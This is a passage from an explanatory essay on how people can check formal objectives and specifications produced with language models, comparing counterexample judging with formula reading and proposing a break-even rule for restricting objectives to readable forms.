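$$(\varphi_1\wedge\neg\varphi_2)\;\vee\;(\neg\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2),$$

and the person says whether it is acceptable. If one formula requires a clean bowl before the cat's first meal and the other before every meal, the solver might produce an evening on which the robot washes the bowl once and fills it twice. The owner can answer without reading either formula, and the answer eliminates one of them.

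Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, use this idea to turn written safety requirements into temporal logic. They argue that inspecting a formula can be as hard as writing it, and that judging a single trajectory is often easier. A language model proposes candidate formulas, and their system, ARTEMIS, asks a person to judge trajectories that split the candidates roughly in half, so each answer removes about half of them. With 16 candidates, a person needs about four answers, while a method that compares candidates pair by pair may need 15. ARTEMIS also splits requirements into parts, so that each trajectory involves only a few variables. For requirements with more than ten candidates, it reduced manual effort by a factor of 2.5 on average compared with earlier methods.

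### Judging examples instead of formulas

In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), Prasad, Austen and colleagues tested whether people do better with such examples than with the formulas. Their tool, PICK, starts from a handful of candidate formulas and shows people examples on which the candidates disagree. It eliminates a candidate after two answers that conflict with it. The researchers compared three groups of 50 people on each problem. One group read the candidates and picked one or said that none was right. The other two groups judged examples, one with the candidates in view and one without.

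The first four problems below concern regular expressions, which are patterns that define permitted strings of text. The last three concern policies about who may access which files or systems.

| Problem | Reading the candidates | Examples, candidates visible | Examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times of day | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates (no candidate was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
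| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Judging examples led to higher scores on every problem, and on five of the seven the gain was significant for at least one of the two groups. The problem about dates is the closest to an audit, because people had to notice that all four candidates were wrong. The share who noticed was 26% among those who only read the candidates and 66% to 70% among those who judged examples. Experience helped little, as none of the 13 people in the reading group who regularly used regular expressions solved both this problem and the one about words.

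Showing people the candidates while they judged the examples made no significant difference. This suggests that a formal language helped these people mainly because software could calculate where two candidates disagree, and much less because they could read it. PICK needs a language in which software can negate expressions, combine them and tell whether two are equivalent, such as regular expressions or linear temporal logic. Small reward trees should allow something similar, because a program can overlay the boxes of two trees and list every region where their rewards differ. Software cannot always compare arbitrary Python programs in this way, even when they are readable.

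Prasad and colleagues also gave three problems in linear temporal logic to people who mostly had no training in it. The participants chose the right formula 56% of the time by judging examples. In two earlier studies, people who had learned the logic got the same problems right 43% and 44% of the time, but they had to write the formula themselves, which is harder than choosing one.

More rejections also meant more false alarms. On the access policies, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as readers to reject every candidate, although one candidate was always right. Prasad and colleagues regard this as the safer mistake, because a person left with no policy knows that something is wrong, while one who picks a subtly wrong policy may find out much later.

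Which examples to show is still an open question. Danas (2016) tested whether the smallest possible counterexample helps crowdworkers reason about a specification, and found that it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Hurley and her co-authors suggest showing trajectories that only just satisfy a formula, which software can find using the robustness score of signal temporal logic. For the jet, one such trajectory would be a flight at 50.1 metres. But no choice of examples can reveal a difference that the language cannot express, such as the one between cat food and chocolate.

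### Language models as reviewers

A language model can explain a formula to people who cannot read it. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has models write a brief explanation of each formula they generate that links its parts to phrases in the original requirement, and considers timeline pictures as a further aid. Halili, Spoletini and Grubb (2025), in *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, had students interpret formulas with and without descriptions from a language model, then used the results to improve the prompt.

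Such explanations could be clearer than the mechanical English in the capture-the-flag study, which made no measurable difference, but the reader must still foresee what the formula allows. An explanation may also repeat a mistake in the formula. A model that has misunderstood "before every meal" as "before the first meal" may well describe the formula as meeting the requirement. Prasad and colleagues object for this reason to tools that use generative AI to check its own output, which doesn't help when the request is unclear or the models share a misconception.

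A model can be more useful if it has to produce something that others can check. In *Rubric Armor*, the repaired rubrics were better when the attacking model had to write a bad answer than when it only described possible faults. Writing a bad answer is closer to searching for a counterexample, whereas a human reader does something more like describing faults. The same approach should work for reward programs. A language model could propose a suspicious trajectory, the program would calculate its score, and a person would need to judge only whether the trajectory deserves that score.

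### When a readable objective is worth its cost

The detection rates make it possible to weigh what a restriction buys against what it costs. The following break-even rule is the author's own and is deliberately crude. Restricting objectives to a readable form pays if

$$p\,H\,(d-d_0)\;>\;A+(1-p)\,f\,C.$$

The left side is the harm avoided. $p$ is the share of learned objectives that are seriously wrong, $H$ is the harm that each one does in use, and $d$ is the share of them that people catch by inspecting the readable form. $d_0$ is the share that engineers would have caught anyway with an unrestricted neural reward model, for example by testing it on ranked trajectories. On the right side, $A$ is the average approximation loss that the restriction adds, $f$ is the share of good objectives that inspectors wrongly reject, and $C$ is the loss from each wrong rejection. The rule assumes that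 engineers replace every bad objective they catch with a harmless one.

Suppose that one objective in ten is seriously wrong and would do 100 units of harm, that the restriction costs 3 units, and that a false alarm costs 5. Set $d_0$ to zero for now. The problem about dates supplies two detection rates, 26% for reading and 68% for judging examples. The false alarm rates are invented, with twice as many for examples as for reading:

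| | Reading only | Judging examples |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate $d$ | 26% | 68% |
| False alarm rate $f$ | 10% | 20% |
| Harm avoided | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Approximation loss plus false alarms | 3 + 0.45 = 3.45 | 3 + 0.9 = 3.9 |
| Does the restriction pay? | No | Yes |

With these numbers, inspectors who only read must catch at least 34.5% of the bad objectives to make the restriction worthwhile. This threshold depends heavily on the stakes. If a bad objective does 1,000 units of harm, even the poor readers avoid 26 units for a loss of 3.45. If the readable form loses most of what people care about, as it might for condolence letters, $A$ could be 10, and even a detection rate of 68% would be too low.

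It also depends on $d_0$. If tests on a neural reward model would catch 40% of the bad objectives, the readable form adds only 28 percentage points. The harm avoided then falls to 2.8, and the restriction is no longer worthwhile. An alignment score like the one Muslimani and colleagues tested raises both $d_0$ and $d$, so better testing can make readable objectives safer and still weaken the case for them.

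Both detection rates come from crowdworkers on a single problem about date formats, so they only illustrate how the rule works. An organisation that wants to use the rule could plant known errors in some of its own objectives and count how many its inspectors find. It could also include correct objectives to measure false alarms.

Such a test would also show how much an approval reduces the chance that an objective is bad. In the example, 10% of objectives are bad before any check. About 8.4% of those that pass a reading are still bad, compared with about 4.3% of those that pass the test with examples. If the organisation drops its other safeguards because an objective has passed a reading, it loses their protection in exchange for a reduction in risk of less than two percentage points.
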